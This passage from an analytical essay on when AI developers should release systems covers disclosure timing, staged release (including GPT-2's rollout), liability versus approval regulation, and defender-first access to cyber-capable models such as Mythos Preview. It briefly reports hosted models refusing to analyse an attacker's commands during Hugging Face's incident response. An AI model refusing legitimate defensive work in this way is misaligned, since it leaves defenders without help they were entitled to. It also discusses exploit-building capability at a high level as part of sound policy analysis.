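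The proof also requires what Urgun and Whitmeyer call *clock domination*, which means that the public must never learn faster than it would have if the developer had been fully transparent from the start. A developer may stay silent for a month and then publish its whole record, but it may not summarize the month's evidence in a way that moves opinion faster than the evidence itself could have.

Without this condition, the developer can persuade the deployer more often by blurring the evidence than by being fully transparent. In the counterexample, the developer stays silent until a certain date and keeps only a verdict on whether the evidence so far favours the good state. The verdict is favourable half the time, and a favourable verdict means a two-thirds chance that the state is good, slightly above the deployer's threshold. The developer then reveals the verdict quickly, just before delay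 becomes very damaging, and persuades the deployer half the time. Under full transparency, the evidence reaches the threshold soon enough in fewer than half of cases. The verdict does better because it combines barely favourable evidence with strongly favourable evidence, and the deployer can't tell which it has received.

A one-line statement on launch day that a system "passed" looks more like this counterexample than the case the main theorem covers. A full log of test runs published the same day would satisfy the condition. It therefore matters a lot to a deployer whether a late disclosure includes the test log or only the result.

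The main theorem also assumes that the deployer waits until the developer stops. If the deployer loses something by waiting and can decide earlier, Urgun and Whitmeyer need a stricter condition, under which the developer can't catch up after a silence by disclosing faster than evidence arrives. Any such plan that the deployer is willing to follow then has a fully transparent version at least as good for both sides. But neither result means the developer will test for longer, and a transparent developer can still stop at a convenient moment.

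### Silence on a schedule

Grossman's buyers treat a seller's silence as bad news because the seller could have spoken, but a silence that everyone expected need not be bad news. In *Real Option AI*, Buhai (2025) models an AI company that controls how often it publishes noisy results about performance and safety. The company can also make hidden changes to its product, either a *patch*, which is cheap and easy to reverse, or a *pivot*, such as a new base model, which costs more and is harder to reverse. A buyer adopts the product once public opinion of it is high enough.

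The company announces its publication rule in advance, and everyone can see whether it is currently publishing. If the company loses little enough by pausing publication, its best policy includes short pauses when it is nearly indifferent between two courses of action. Buhai calls this *local silence*. During a pause, opinion of the product may still drift predictably, but no new result can make it jump. The company then makes a definite change instead of wavering between options.

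Since the company has announced the rule, the pause in the basic version of the model isn't an extra sign of trouble. In a more detailed version, however, the company ties the pause to its private information, so outsiders can infer roughly where that information lies. Buhai makes this effect small by keeping the quiet range narrow.

The model predicts that companies publish fewer and less varied results just before a major release, then a burst of results at release. Buhai proposes checking this against release notes, evaluation reports and similar documents. On its own, this pattern would be weak evidence for the model, because staff busy with a launch might also publish less.

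Real developers rarely publish a rule for when they will release safety results, so their pauses are ambiguous. In the model, public information also comes only from the company, whereas an outside evaluator could publish results during a pause. A developer that doesn't want deployers to read anything into a pause could announce its publication dates before it knows the results, and then keep to them.

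### Who waits longer?

All these results are theorems about simplified players, not observations of AI companies. They also measure waiting differently. Orlov and colleagues compare the decision with one made without the extra information, while Henry and Ottaviani compare how much evidence the approver requires.

| Model and case | Who favours speed | Who can commit | Outside results expected | Does the deployer wait longer or less? |
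|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orlov and colleagues: late full report | Deployer | The party with the information | About the release's value, not its safety | Longer |
| Orlov and colleagues: pipetting | Deployer | Nobody | About value only | Longer for some systems |
| Orlov and colleagues: eager developer | Developer | Nobody | About value only | Less for good systems, longer for bad ones |
| Orlov and colleagues: eager developer that can stay quiet | Developer | Developer | About value only | Less |
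| Bizzotto and colleagues: close deadline, moderately accurate report | Developer | Nobody | Yes | Longer, sometimes until the deadline |
| Bizzotto and colleagues: distant deadline or none | Developer | Nobody | Yes | Less |
| Henry and Ottaviani: one request | Developer | Developer, to ask only once | No | Least evidence required |
| Henry and Ottaviani: announced standard | Developer | Deployer or regulator | No | More evidence than with one request |
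| Henry and Ottaviani: open-ended demands | Developer | Nobody | No | Most evidence required |
| Urgun and Whitmeyer: full transparency | Developer | Developer | No | No longer on average than with blurred results that lead to the same beliefs |
| Buhai: local silence | Developer, in the simplest case | Developer, to a public schedule | No | No general answer |

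## When is a limited release better than waiting or releasing fully?

Instead of waiting or releasing fully, a developer can use a *staged release*, which starts with a limited group of users or a limited version of the system and widens access later. The first users benefit while an outside evaluator is still working, and they may run into problems that no tester thought of. But if the system is dangerous, even the first stage lets some of the harm happen.

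### What a developer can hold back

A developer can limit a release by capping the number of users. It can also switch off the riskiest functions, release a smaller model, or forbid certain uses. It can monitor how people use the system and cut off anyone who misuses it.

Different limits prevent different harms. Halving the number of users roughly halves the harm from mistakes that any user might make, but a single skilled criminal among the remaining users may be enough for a serious attack. Switching off the function needed for that attack protects against it even if millions of people have access. Monitoring helps only if somebody reacts in time. The choice of first users also matters, so developers sometimes give a system to cyber defenders before anyone else.

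*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) ranks ways of releasing a system from fully closed to fully open. An API falls between a hosted chat page and downloadable weights. It can allow more kinds of use than a chat page, such as fine-tuning, while the developer can still track activity, limit requests and revoke access. Tighter limits leave outside researchers less to work with.

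### Serving 20% of users for four weeks

In the worked example, waiting four weeks for the outside evaluation causes a loss of 8. Suppose the developer serves 20% of its users during those weeks and so recovers 20% of that loss, or 1.6. There is a 5% chance that the system is dangerous, in which case the limited release causes some harm, h, before the evaluator reports. The average harm is therefore 0.05h. Ignoring anything the developer learns from use, the limited release is better than waiting only if h is below 32, about 3% of the full loss of 1,000.

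Whether the harm would stay below 32 depends on how it arises. If a dangerous system's harm of 1,000 is spread evenly over a year of full use, serving 20% of users for four weeks causes about 15, so the limited release is worthwhile. If the harm comes from one criminal who needs the system for only an afternoon, and who has a 20% chance of being among the early users, the expected harm is 200. The developer should then wait, although even this limited release would be much better than releasing to everyone immediately.

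The best reasons for limiting a release to a small group are that harm may grow faster than the number of users, or that the developer can learn nearly as much from a few users as from many. If instead harm and benefit both grow in proportion to the number of users, then whatever justifies serving 20% of them for four weeks also justifies serving all of them, as long as the developer can still withdraw the system afterwards.

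What a developer learns from use during a limited release can be worth more than the benefit the release recovers. Out of 1,000 systems, 10 are dangerous but pass the outside evaluation. If the limited stage exposed half of them before full release, it would add 5 to the average value and be worthwhile for any harm up to 132. But early reports can be wrong, and if they led the developer to abandon 6% of the safe systems that had passed, this extra gain would disappear.

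A limited release can also make an evaluation worthwhile when it would otherwise take too long. Waiting 20 weeks loses 40 in value, which leaves an average of 35.5, less than the 45 from releasing now. If the developer could serve half its users during those weeks, the average would rise to 55.5 before subtracting harm. The limited release is then better than full release if a dangerous system would do less than 210 of harm during that time.

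In Tewari's model, a customer's pilot project produces no useful work, but the customer learns about its own data, staff and procedures. The pilot is better than waiting exactly when that knowledge is worth more than the pilot costs. A successful pilot of this kind may therefore reveal very little about whether the system is dangerous.

### Why open weights fail the test

If the developer gives the weights to 20% of users, any of them can pass on a copy. The limited release can then cause the full loss of 1,000, about 30 times the limit, and a bad evaluation result four weeks later can't undo it. Even if the chosen users do no harm themselves, a 10% chance of a leak raises the average harm from a dangerous system to 100.

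Solaiman calls restrictions on who may download a model unreliable because the developer can't fully monitor whether users share it, though the restrictions still make sharing harder. Security also matters before the developer allows any downloads. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion through hosted access first and release the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release began.

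A developer that wants to release open weights can still host the model while outsiders evaluate it. It can also publish weaker versions first. These can't be recalled, but they should do less harm.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI released weaker versions of GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, before releasing the full model. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that OpenAI withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought this was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt. OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" only in May, three months after it first withheld the model. It completed the last stage by releasing the full model on November 5, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion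 Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019).

| Date in 2019 | Parameters released | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Some other researchers could reproduce its results |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model this capable |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

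OpenAI also shared the larger models privately. By August, four research organisations were studying the full model, including how terrorists might use it and how easily software could detect its text. In research from Cornell University, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. OpenAI said results like these made it more cautious. It still planned to release the full model within a few months, unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version gave it reason not to.

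The findings in November were mixed. Readers gave the full GPT-2 model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the previous, smaller version. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, and OpenAI's own detector caught only about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI still released the model, because other developers had released larger ones since August and it wanted to complete a full staged release as a test case for others.

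OpenAI gained nine months of research and public discussion. It is less clear that any result short of a disaster would have stopped the next stage. In May the company listed the factors it considered, including evidence of real use and the likelihood of replication, but it didn't say how bad any of them would have to be to stop the next stage. Anyone could download the smaller models, so OpenAI couldn't see most of what people did with them, and it acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat. The lack of strong evidence of misuse was therefore only weak reassurance.

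### Who decides whether to run a limited stage?

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) compares a developer's choices with those that would be best for society. In its model, the developer first decides how far to go beyond existing systems. Systems that go further are more useful, but their side effects are harder to predict. The developer can then release the system to everyone or run a *beta test*, releasing it to a small group to learn something about the harm. In a second period, the developer uses what it has learned to decide whether to release the system fully or withdraw it.

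The developer charges users the full value of the system, so it collects the whole benefit. But it suffers from the harm only as one member of the public. Let b be the net benefit to each user, and e the harm that each person can expect from one user's use. With N households and one developer, society should release the system without a beta test only if

b ≥ (N + 1)e

while the developer will do so whenever b ≥ e. If there are nine households and b is 100, the developer skips the test for any e up to 100, but society would want one once e is above 10. The same difference affects the second period, when the developer keeps selling some systems that society would withdraw.

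If everyone agrees on the risks, a developer that must pay for all the harm its system causes has the same interests as society when it decides what to build and whether to test and release it.

This solution doesn't work if there is a cap on liability. Suppose the developer in the worked example earns 100 from any release and can never owe more than it earned. Releasing a dangerous system then leaves it with 0, the same as not releasing. It therefore has no financial reason to hold back even a system that it thinks is 90% likely to be dangerous, or to spend anything on finding out whether the system is dangerous.

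The regulator could instead charge for the expected harm before release, which works even with a cap. In the worked example, the charge would be 50 for an untested system and about 12 for one that had passed the outside evaluation, so the developer would have a good reason to get the evaluation. But if the regulator and the developer disagree about the risk, the right charge depends on what the developer really believes, and a developer could lower its bill by pretending to be pessimistic.

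If the regulator requires approval but no beta test, it learns nothing between the two periods and has to rely on its first estimate of the harm. It also decides only after the developer has built the system. It could announce that it will reject any system that is more ambitious than society wants, but the developer has little reason to believe this, because once a beneficial system exists, rejecting it would only make society worse off.

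A regulator can combine beta testing with approval. It examines the finished system and either allows full release or requires a beta test, then uses the test results to approve or forbid the system. Guerreiro and colleagues show that, for any given system, this leads to the best decisions for society. But developers still tend to build riskier systems than they should, because they keep the revenue from anything approved and bear little of the remaining harm.

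Society may want more ambitious systems when it can test them before full release. In one of the paper's numerical examples, any new system has a 90% chance of being harmful. Without regulation, the developer chooses an innovation level of 0.6 and releases immediately. Society would choose 0.16 if it had to release to everyone, but 10.7 if it could run a beta test first. This difference depends on the test harming almost nobody and fully revealing whether the system is harmful.

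Real tests may need many users to reveal anything. An appendix to the paper sets the chance of a successful test at (m/k)^α, where m is the number of testers and k is the number needed for certainty. With half the necessary testers, the chance of success is 71% if α is 0.5 but only 12.5% if α is 3. When α is above 1, it is best to test a risky system with all k testers or not at all, rather than with a smaller group.

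### Approval, withdrawal or liability

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) studies a firm that keeps learning about its product after release. The firm pays for research before release. Afterwards, it gets new evidence at no direct cost, but a bad product does harm for as long as it stays on the market.

The best policy sets three thresholds for the probability that the product is good. The firm gives up on research if the probability falls to the lowest threshold, releases the product if it reaches the highest, and withdraws a released product if it falls to the middle one. A product can therefore stay on the market with evidence that would have been too weak to justify launching it. Withdrawal is permanent in the model, so it can be worth accepting a small expected loss for a while to keep learning.

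Left alone, the firm would release immediately and never withdraw, because it earns the same from good and bad products. Which form of regulation works best depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the firm:

- If the firm receives all the benefit, making it liable for all the harm is enough.
- If others receive a small part, the regulator should control both approval and withdrawal. Liability then discourages the firm from spending too long on products that it should abandon.
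- If others receive a large part, liability would discourage research that society wants, so the regulator should drop it. It should also approve products on weaker evidence, and withdraw them less readily, than would be ideal if the research happened anyway.

If research is cheap, the threat of forced withdrawal also makes a firm launch later than it would if liability led it to withdraw at the same point. The firm waits for stronger evidence because that should keep the product on the market for longer.

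Henry and colleagues find a similar pattern across industries. Regulators rely mostly on liability for ordinary consumer products, whose benefits go largely to the buyer and seller. Drugs, which have large benefits for public health, face long trials but little liability. Aircraft are in between. Drugs take an average of twelve years from preclinical testing to approval in the United States, while tests of the Boeing 737 MAX lasted less than two years.

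A hosted AI system that brings large benefits to the public looks more like a drug, which would favour lenient approval and little liability. But in the basic model, the harm ends when the firm withdraws the product, and withdrawal costs nothing. Open weights make withdrawal impossible, so the regulator has only approval and liability left. If the developer also can't pay for the damage, or nobody can trace it to a particular system, liability is weak too. The regulator then has to rely mostly on approval, and leniency is much harder to justify.

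### When a quiet stage misleads

Four weeks of limited access without any trouble is reassuring only if a dangerous system would probably have caused trouble that somebody noticed.

The early users in a limited release may be unusually safe. If one person in 100,000 would use a system for a serious crime, a limited release to 1,000 ordinary users has about a 1% chance of including such a person. A 95% chance would require about 300,000 users. Developers also tend to choose early users they trust, and a criminal who does get in may wait for the full release to avoid losing access.

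*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board choose the early users, to cover a wider range of uses. A board could also reassure outside auditors who fear that the developer will take away their access if they publish something unflattering. Rare crimes would still be hard to observe, so the developer would need to test for them directly.

A limited release can miss harms that take a long time to appear. If half of all dangerous systems would cause visible harm within six months, at a steady rate, a four-week stage would expose only about 10% of them. For a system thought to have a 5% chance of being dangerous, a stage with no visible harm would lower that chance to 4.5%, which hardly changes the decision. Guerreiro and colleagues similarly argue that even if a beta test finds little harm, withdrawing the system can be right when enough uncertainty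 about its long-run effects remains.

A limited release can also make it harder to stop. Hospitals or banks may rebuild their work around the system, and withdrawing it would then do damage. In the worked example, a developer with no further evaluation to wait for should stop once the chance of danger is above 9.1%. If stopping causes a loss of 50, that threshold rises to 13.6%. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies cases where the regulator can learn about harm only after an activity begins and undoing the activity is costly. It finds that under some conditions the regulator should promise not to reconsider its approval. The original approval would then have to be sound without later evidence.

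The findings from a limited release are useful only if they can change the decision to release fully. If the developer serves 20% of users for four weeks and then releases to everyone whatever the evaluator finds, the average value is at most 45 − 8 + 1.6 = 38.6, compared with 45 for releasing to everyone on the first day.

### Deciding when to widen access

A good rule states in advance which evidence will widen access and which will stop it. Suppose the developer in the worked example is serving 20% of its users, a dangerous system would do 20 of harm every four weeks at that level, and another four-week outside evaluation is available. Ignoring what it might learn from use, the developer should act as follows:

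| Current chance of danger | Best action |
|---|---|
| Below about 2% | Release to everyone |
| 2% to 8% | Keep serving the 20% during the evaluation |
| 8% to 28% | Suspend access during the evaluation |
| Above 28% | Withdraw the system |

Nobody can measure these probabilities precisely, so a practical rule would rely on observable events. For example, a developer could suspend access after one confirmed case of the system seriously helping an attacker, and delay the next stage of the release until outsiders have tested the same safeguards that users will encounter.

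The rule should also set a minimum amount of use, because "four weeks without an incident" could mean that hardly anybody used the system. It should specify how many people must use the system, for which tasks and with what monitoring, and hold access at its current level until that evidence arrives. If the developer substantially changes the model or its safeguards, the count should start again.

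The developer will be tempted to relax the rule when customers are already asking for access, just as the regulator in Guerreiro and colleagues' model would be tempted to approve a system it had promised to reject. Publishing the rule beforehand makes changes easier to notice, and giving an outside body a say in the decision makes quiet changes harder. Early customers should also know from the start that they might lose access, so that they keep a replacement ready and stopping the release disrupts them less.

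## When should defenders get a dual-use system before the public?

An AI system that finds flaws in software is *dual-use*, because a company can use it to repair its programs and a criminal can use it to break into them. The developer can give defenders a head start by opening the system to people who protect software first and to everyone else later. This *defender-first window* differs from an ordinary staged release, which starts with a small group to limit what can go wrong. Defenders are meant to use the window to fix flaws before attackers can use the same system to find them, and if they do nothing with their early access, it only delays the release.

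The developer can't avoid the problem by releasing only the defensive abilities. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) lists defensive abilities next to their uses in an attack. A system that finds flaws for a program's owner can also find them for an intruder, and the skills for writing and testing *patches* (repairs) also help with writing *exploits*, programs that use a flaw to carry out an attack.

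The security industry already gives defenders a head start in another way. People who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker privately and often allow 90 days for a patch before they publish. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) explains that this works only if attackers don't find the flaw in the meantime and users install the patch before attackers can work out what it fixed. AI makes both less likely, because anyone with the same model can find the same flaw, and the time needed to turn a patch into an exploit has fallen from days or weeks to hours. Giving defenders the model first could restore part of the head start.

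### What Mozilla did with early access

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, got early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic withheld from the public and offered to selected defenders. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, published in April 2026, reports that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that the model had identified. An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 security fixes. Part of the increase probably came from Mozilla's own search software, which had improved a lot between the two searches.

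Of the 271 vulnerabilities, 180 had a high severity rating, 80 a moderate one and 11 a low one, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. A high rating means that normal browsing, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw. But Firefox has several layers of protection, so an attacker usually needs to combine a few flaws to take over the browser, and Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits to check which flaws would work.

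Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code. Mozilla had already used public models to build a system for removing duplicate reports, judging the rest and getting fixes to users, so it was ready when its early access to Mythos Preview began. A project with two volunteer maintainers could receive the same reports and have nobody free to deal with them.

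Mozilla thinks defenders will benefit in the long run if software flaws become easy to find. Attackers have had an advantage because they could spend months looking for one flaw, while defenders had to find them all. That advantage shrinks if software has a finite number of flaws and machines can find every one. Mozilla adds that defenders could lose this benefit if AI-written programs become too complicated for people to understand.

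But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone by itself. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that patching older software is slow, especially where organisations must test every change to avoid disrupting their operations. Even Mozilla normally keeps detailed reports private for several months after a fix, because some users are slow to update.

### A race to patch or exploit

Landolt and colleagues model the developer's choice as a game. The developer first announces a window of some number of weeks. The defender gets the new model immediately, while the attacker has to use the previous one until the window ends. They then compete over the same one to three flaws for 48 weeks.

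Each side attempts one step a week. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit, and can then damage unpatched machines every week. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also find the flaw faster by comparing the old and new versions of the program.

Better AI raises the chance that a step succeeds. A step with a weekly chance κ takes 1/κ weeks on average. For Mythos Preview, the paper puts the weekly chance at 0.31 for finding a flaw, 0.31 for writing a patch, 0.37 for testing it and 0.26 for building an exploit. Shipping takes one week. The average times are therefore

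- patch: 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10 weeks
- exploit: 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7 weeks

The same sums for the paper's other models, ignoring the attacker's shortcut, give:

| Defender's model | Attacker's model | Weeks to a shipped patch | Weeks to a working exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 35 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 12 |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 10 | 7 |
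| Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 12 |

If both sides get Mythos Preview, both work faster, but the attacker finishes three weeks before the defender. If only the defender gets it, the defender finishes first. Keeping it from everyone doesn't give the defender the same advantage, because both sides still have equal tools.

In the full game, giving both sides steadily better models, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's losses hardly changed, falling from 13.8 to 13.2, where 1 is the damage from a week of exploiting a flaw nobody has patched. Landolt and colleagues conclude that the gap between the two sides matters more than how advanced their shared technology is. They attribute this to the defender's longer list of steps. But the defender has the same list in the first row of the table and is slightly ahead there. The defender's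 disadvantage with Mythos Preview therefore also depends on the paper's estimate that the newest model improved attack more than defence.

### How long should the window be?

The developer in the game wants to reduce the defender's losses but also loses 0.05 for each week it delays public release. For Mythos Preview and two flaws, the developer does best by giving the defender access 24 weeks before the public. Compared with immediate public release, this reduces the defender's losses by 3.48, while the developer loses 1.2 from the delay. Attack frequency falls from 0.34 to 0.27.

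The best window is about half as long with only one flaw. Landolt and colleagues drew 150 random sets of success rates to see how much the answer depended on them. For Mythos Preview, a window of some length was best in 95% of the draws, with a median of 12 weeks and most values between 9 and 15. For the three earlier model releases they studied, a window was best in 80% to 87% of draws, with medians of 11 to 25 weeks.

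I would treat the direction of this result more seriously than the number of weeks.

Going from one flaw to two doubled the best length for the defenders' early-access window, and real programs have far more than two flaws. The value used for the loss from delay isn't based on data either. The researchers tried a range of values and chose one at which the best length wasn't obvious, and a higher value would shorten the window.

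Five copies of GPT-5.1 estimated the weekly success rates from published test results, each playing a security expert such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. The random draws reflect how much their estimates differed. If all five made the same mistake, which seems quite possible for copies of one model, the 95% figure wouldn't account for it.

Across the range of rates tested, the defender's results depended most on how quickly it could write and test patches. Early access to a model that finds flaws may therefore do more good if the developer also pays for people or tools to test the patches.

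### Attackers who find another way

In Landolt and colleagues' game, attackers can't get an equally good model until the window ends. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) drops this assumption. A government agency or a rich criminal group might steal the model's weights, train a copy on its answers, buy access through an intermediary or use a comparable foreign model. Commey calls any model good enough for the task a *substitute*. Defenders can look for substitutes too, but a small hospital has fewer ways to get one.

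Suppose that well-equipped attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year and ordinary defenders at 0.70 (Commey's illustrative values). After a year of restricted access, the attackers have a 61% chance of having a substitute and the defenders 50%. Public release would raise both to 100%, adding 39 percentage points for the attackers and 50 for the defenders.

Commey also adds up access over time, counting later years for less. With a discount rate ρ, a group that finds substitutes at rate λ can expect

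λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

discounted years of access while the developer restricts the model. This increases with λ, so restriction gives attackers more access than defenders exactly when they find substitutes faster. With a discount rate of 0.35, the attackers get 2.09 discounted years and the defenders 1.90.

This isn't enough to justify public release, because less skilled criminals may have no substitute for the model, and release would give them nearly its full benefit. Release can also help attackers more than defenders. If attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, release adds 82 points for attackers after a year and 22 for defenders.

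### Will defenders finish in time?

A defender-first window creates a real head start only if the chosen defenders put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Let μ be the rate at which defenders finish, λ the rate at which attackers find substitutes, and τ the length of the window in years. The probability density for defenders finishing at time t is μe^(−μt), and the chance that attackers still have no substitute by then is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two and integrating from 0 to τ gives

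μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

If defenders are expected to complete 4 deployments a year and attackers to find 0.95 substitutes, defenders finish first within a three-month window 57% of the time. Attackers find a substitute first 14% of the time. In the other 29% of cases, the window ends before either side has finished, so at these rates slow deployment causes more failures than early substitution.

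| Deployments a year | Substitutions a year | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | No end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 | 57% | 74% | 80% | 81% |
| 2.5 | 0.95 | 42% | 60% | 70% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 8% | 10% | 11% | 11% |

Nobody has measured these rates. The deployment rate of 4 is the highest in Commey's main tests, and 2.5 is the paper's standard value. Still, in the table, raising the deployment rate from 2.5 to 4 helps almost as much as doubling a three-month window. In the last row, even a window that never ends would nearly always fail.

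Commey cites AISI's finding from July 2026 that leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The 24-week window from *The Oracle's Gambit* is about five and a half months, so attackers might be able to download something comparable before it ended. But some attackers may need longer than the lag between releases. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it, which many criminals won't have.

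Commey then compares four policies: permanent controlled access, a defender-first window followed by open weights, immediate open weights with safeguards, and immediate open weights with few restrictions. With the standard values, the defender-first window does slightly better than safeguarded open weights. Its best length is 1.72 years, but this is close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed, so it isn't a recommendation.

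Safeguarded open weights were best in 43.6% of 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and the defender-first window was best in 31.3%. These percentages aren't probabilities, and they varied a lot with the ranges Commey used for the assumptions. For example, controlled access was best in 7.7% of cases with the narrowest ranges and 32.3% with the widest. Controlled access did well when many unskilled attackers were waiting for access and skilled ones were slow to find substitutes.

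### Making defenders pay for breaches

Early access doesn't ensure that a company will spend money on repairs, especially if its customers bear most of the harm from a breach. In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) models a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, but the attacker needs only one to break in. A policymaker chooses how long the bank has the AI system to itself and how much of the harm the bank must pay for.

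Making the bank pay for all the harm can lead it to spend too much on security. An attacker who expects the bank to fix its flaws soon has a reason to attack sooner. Suppose higher liability makes the bank spend another 5 on security. This would prevent 8 of expected harm if the attacker didn't react, but only 4, less than the spending cost, if the attacker speeds up.

The attacker can't begin during the defenders' early-access window, so stronger incentives have time to work. A longer window therefore calls for at least as much liability as a shorter one, and full liability is best if the window is long enough. But the window also delays access for everyone else. If that delay does enough harm, a shorter window with partial liability can be better.

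The best policy can be to withhold the system, stage its release or release it immediately, depending on these trade-offs. The more valuable general access is, the stronger the case for a short window and weaker liability. When AI makes both sides better at finding flaws, staged access is the best choice in more situations, but the window doesn't necessarily get longer. These results apply when the bank starts with little exposure to attack, so they may not carry over to an organisation with decades of neglected software.

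### Where the three models disagree

| | Landolt and colleagues | Commey | Gans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets early access? | A single defender that represents all of them | Selected defenders, who protect only part of the software in use | The bank whose software is at risk |
| What ends the head start? | The release date set by the developer | The release date, or a substitute if attackers find one first | The end of the period that excludes the attacker |
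| What would reverse the advice to use a window? | Attackers get an equally good model early, or delay becomes too harmful | Attackers find substitutes much faster than defenders deploy protection | Other people lose too much by waiting |

The first row matters more than it may seem to. In Landolt and colleagues' game, the defender with early access can patch every flaw in dispute, but a real hospital may depend on a program whose maker wasn't given early access. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) distinguishes "keystone" defenders, critical organisations with immature security, and less critical groups that can multiply other people's efforts. Large software companies are easy to choose and can fix programs that millions of people use. The organisations with immature security may need help as well as access.

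The main difficulty also differs across the three models. It is the defender's long list of steps for Landolt and colleagues, the attacker's other sources of AI for Commey, and the bank's motivation for Gans. A developer could solve any one of these problems and still offer a useless early-access window. Ninety days of exclusive access won't help a motivated bank if attackers have a substitute in the first week. A bank with no reason to make repairs won't benefit even from a year without substitutes.

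### Results from a real window

In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) studied what happened when Anthropic gave selected firms early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Mosk compared 13 of these firms with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms excluded, using public records from October 2025 to September 2026.

The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese firms, an increase of about 36 per firm each month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose even more, to about two and a half times the earlier level. When Mosk used large non-Chinese firms for comparison, the increase was only about 40%, and the estimate was less certain.

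The firms didn't get slower at fixing flaws that outsiders reported. But these figures cover only flaws that somebody fixed and disclosed. Anthropic said its partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws within a month, while Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month, so many flaws may still have been waiting for a patch.

The results for attacks are harder to interpret. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds relative to the Chinese firms. But that share would also fall if firms disclosed many more flaws and attackers exploited the same number. In the comparison with large non-Chinese firms, the number of exploited flaws didn't change, so the extra disclosures don't seem to have given attackers more to exploit. Mosk's results are consistent with defenders finding flaws before attackers did, but they don't show that the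 window reduced the number of successful attacks.

Firms without access to Mythos Preview may also have benefited. Independent researchers who had worked only on the selected firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws in that software and about two and a half times as many in other software. They seem to have moved to software that Mythos Preview had not already searched.

### What an evaluator could measure during the window

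Outside evaluators usually try to find out whether a system is dangerous. When a system can find and exploit flaws, everyone may already agree that it is. It would then be more useful to assess how much of the danger defenders have removed, and evaluators could start while defenders have the system and the public doesn't.

- **Repairs:** The evaluator could follow a sample of flaws from discovery to a tested patch, then check how many users have installed it. Mosk could see when makers fixed a flaw but not whether users were protected.
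- **Coverage:** A list of widely used programs would show which ones nobody with early access is examining.
- **Substitutes:** The evaluator could regularly give the same tasks to public models. On one test of building exploits, Mosk reports scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 21.4 for GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.
- **Blocked defenders:** Safeguards can stop legitimate work. When the AI platform Hugging Face investigated an attack on its systems in July 2026, hosted models refused to analyse the attacker's commands, as Commey describes. It used GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead.

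Some results will arrive too late for a 12-week window. For example, an evaluator must wait three months after flaws are disclosed to learn what share of them attackers exploit in that time. It would therefore have to rely mostly on repairs and substitutes, which it can observe sooner.

The window also leaves time for an ordinary evaluation of the system's safeguards. If the public is already waiting 12 weeks, a four-week evaluation adds no delay, so in the worked example it is worth the full 30.5 instead of 22.5. The evaluation should test the safeguards planned for the public version, since the defenders may be using a version with fewer restrictions.

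Commey recommends tying a defender-first release to concrete milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems. This would make it harder for a developer to label favoured customers "defenders" and give them early access that protects nobody else. But milestones alone could delay the public release indefinitely if the defenders are slow.

The formula for the window gives a rough way to decide whether to extend it. With 2.5 deployments and 0.95 substitutions a year, a three-month window has a 42% chance of success. If neither side has finished by then, a three-month extension also has a 42% chance, because the formula uses constant rates. If the evaluator finds that skilled attackers already have a substitute, an extension has no chance of giving defenders a head start against them. It may still keep the system from less skilled criminals, but it also leaves every defender outside the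 chosen group without the system.

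## What does waiting cost when rivals release and the developer uses the system itself?

In the worked example, each week of delay subtracts 2. That figure combines several losses, which fall on different people.

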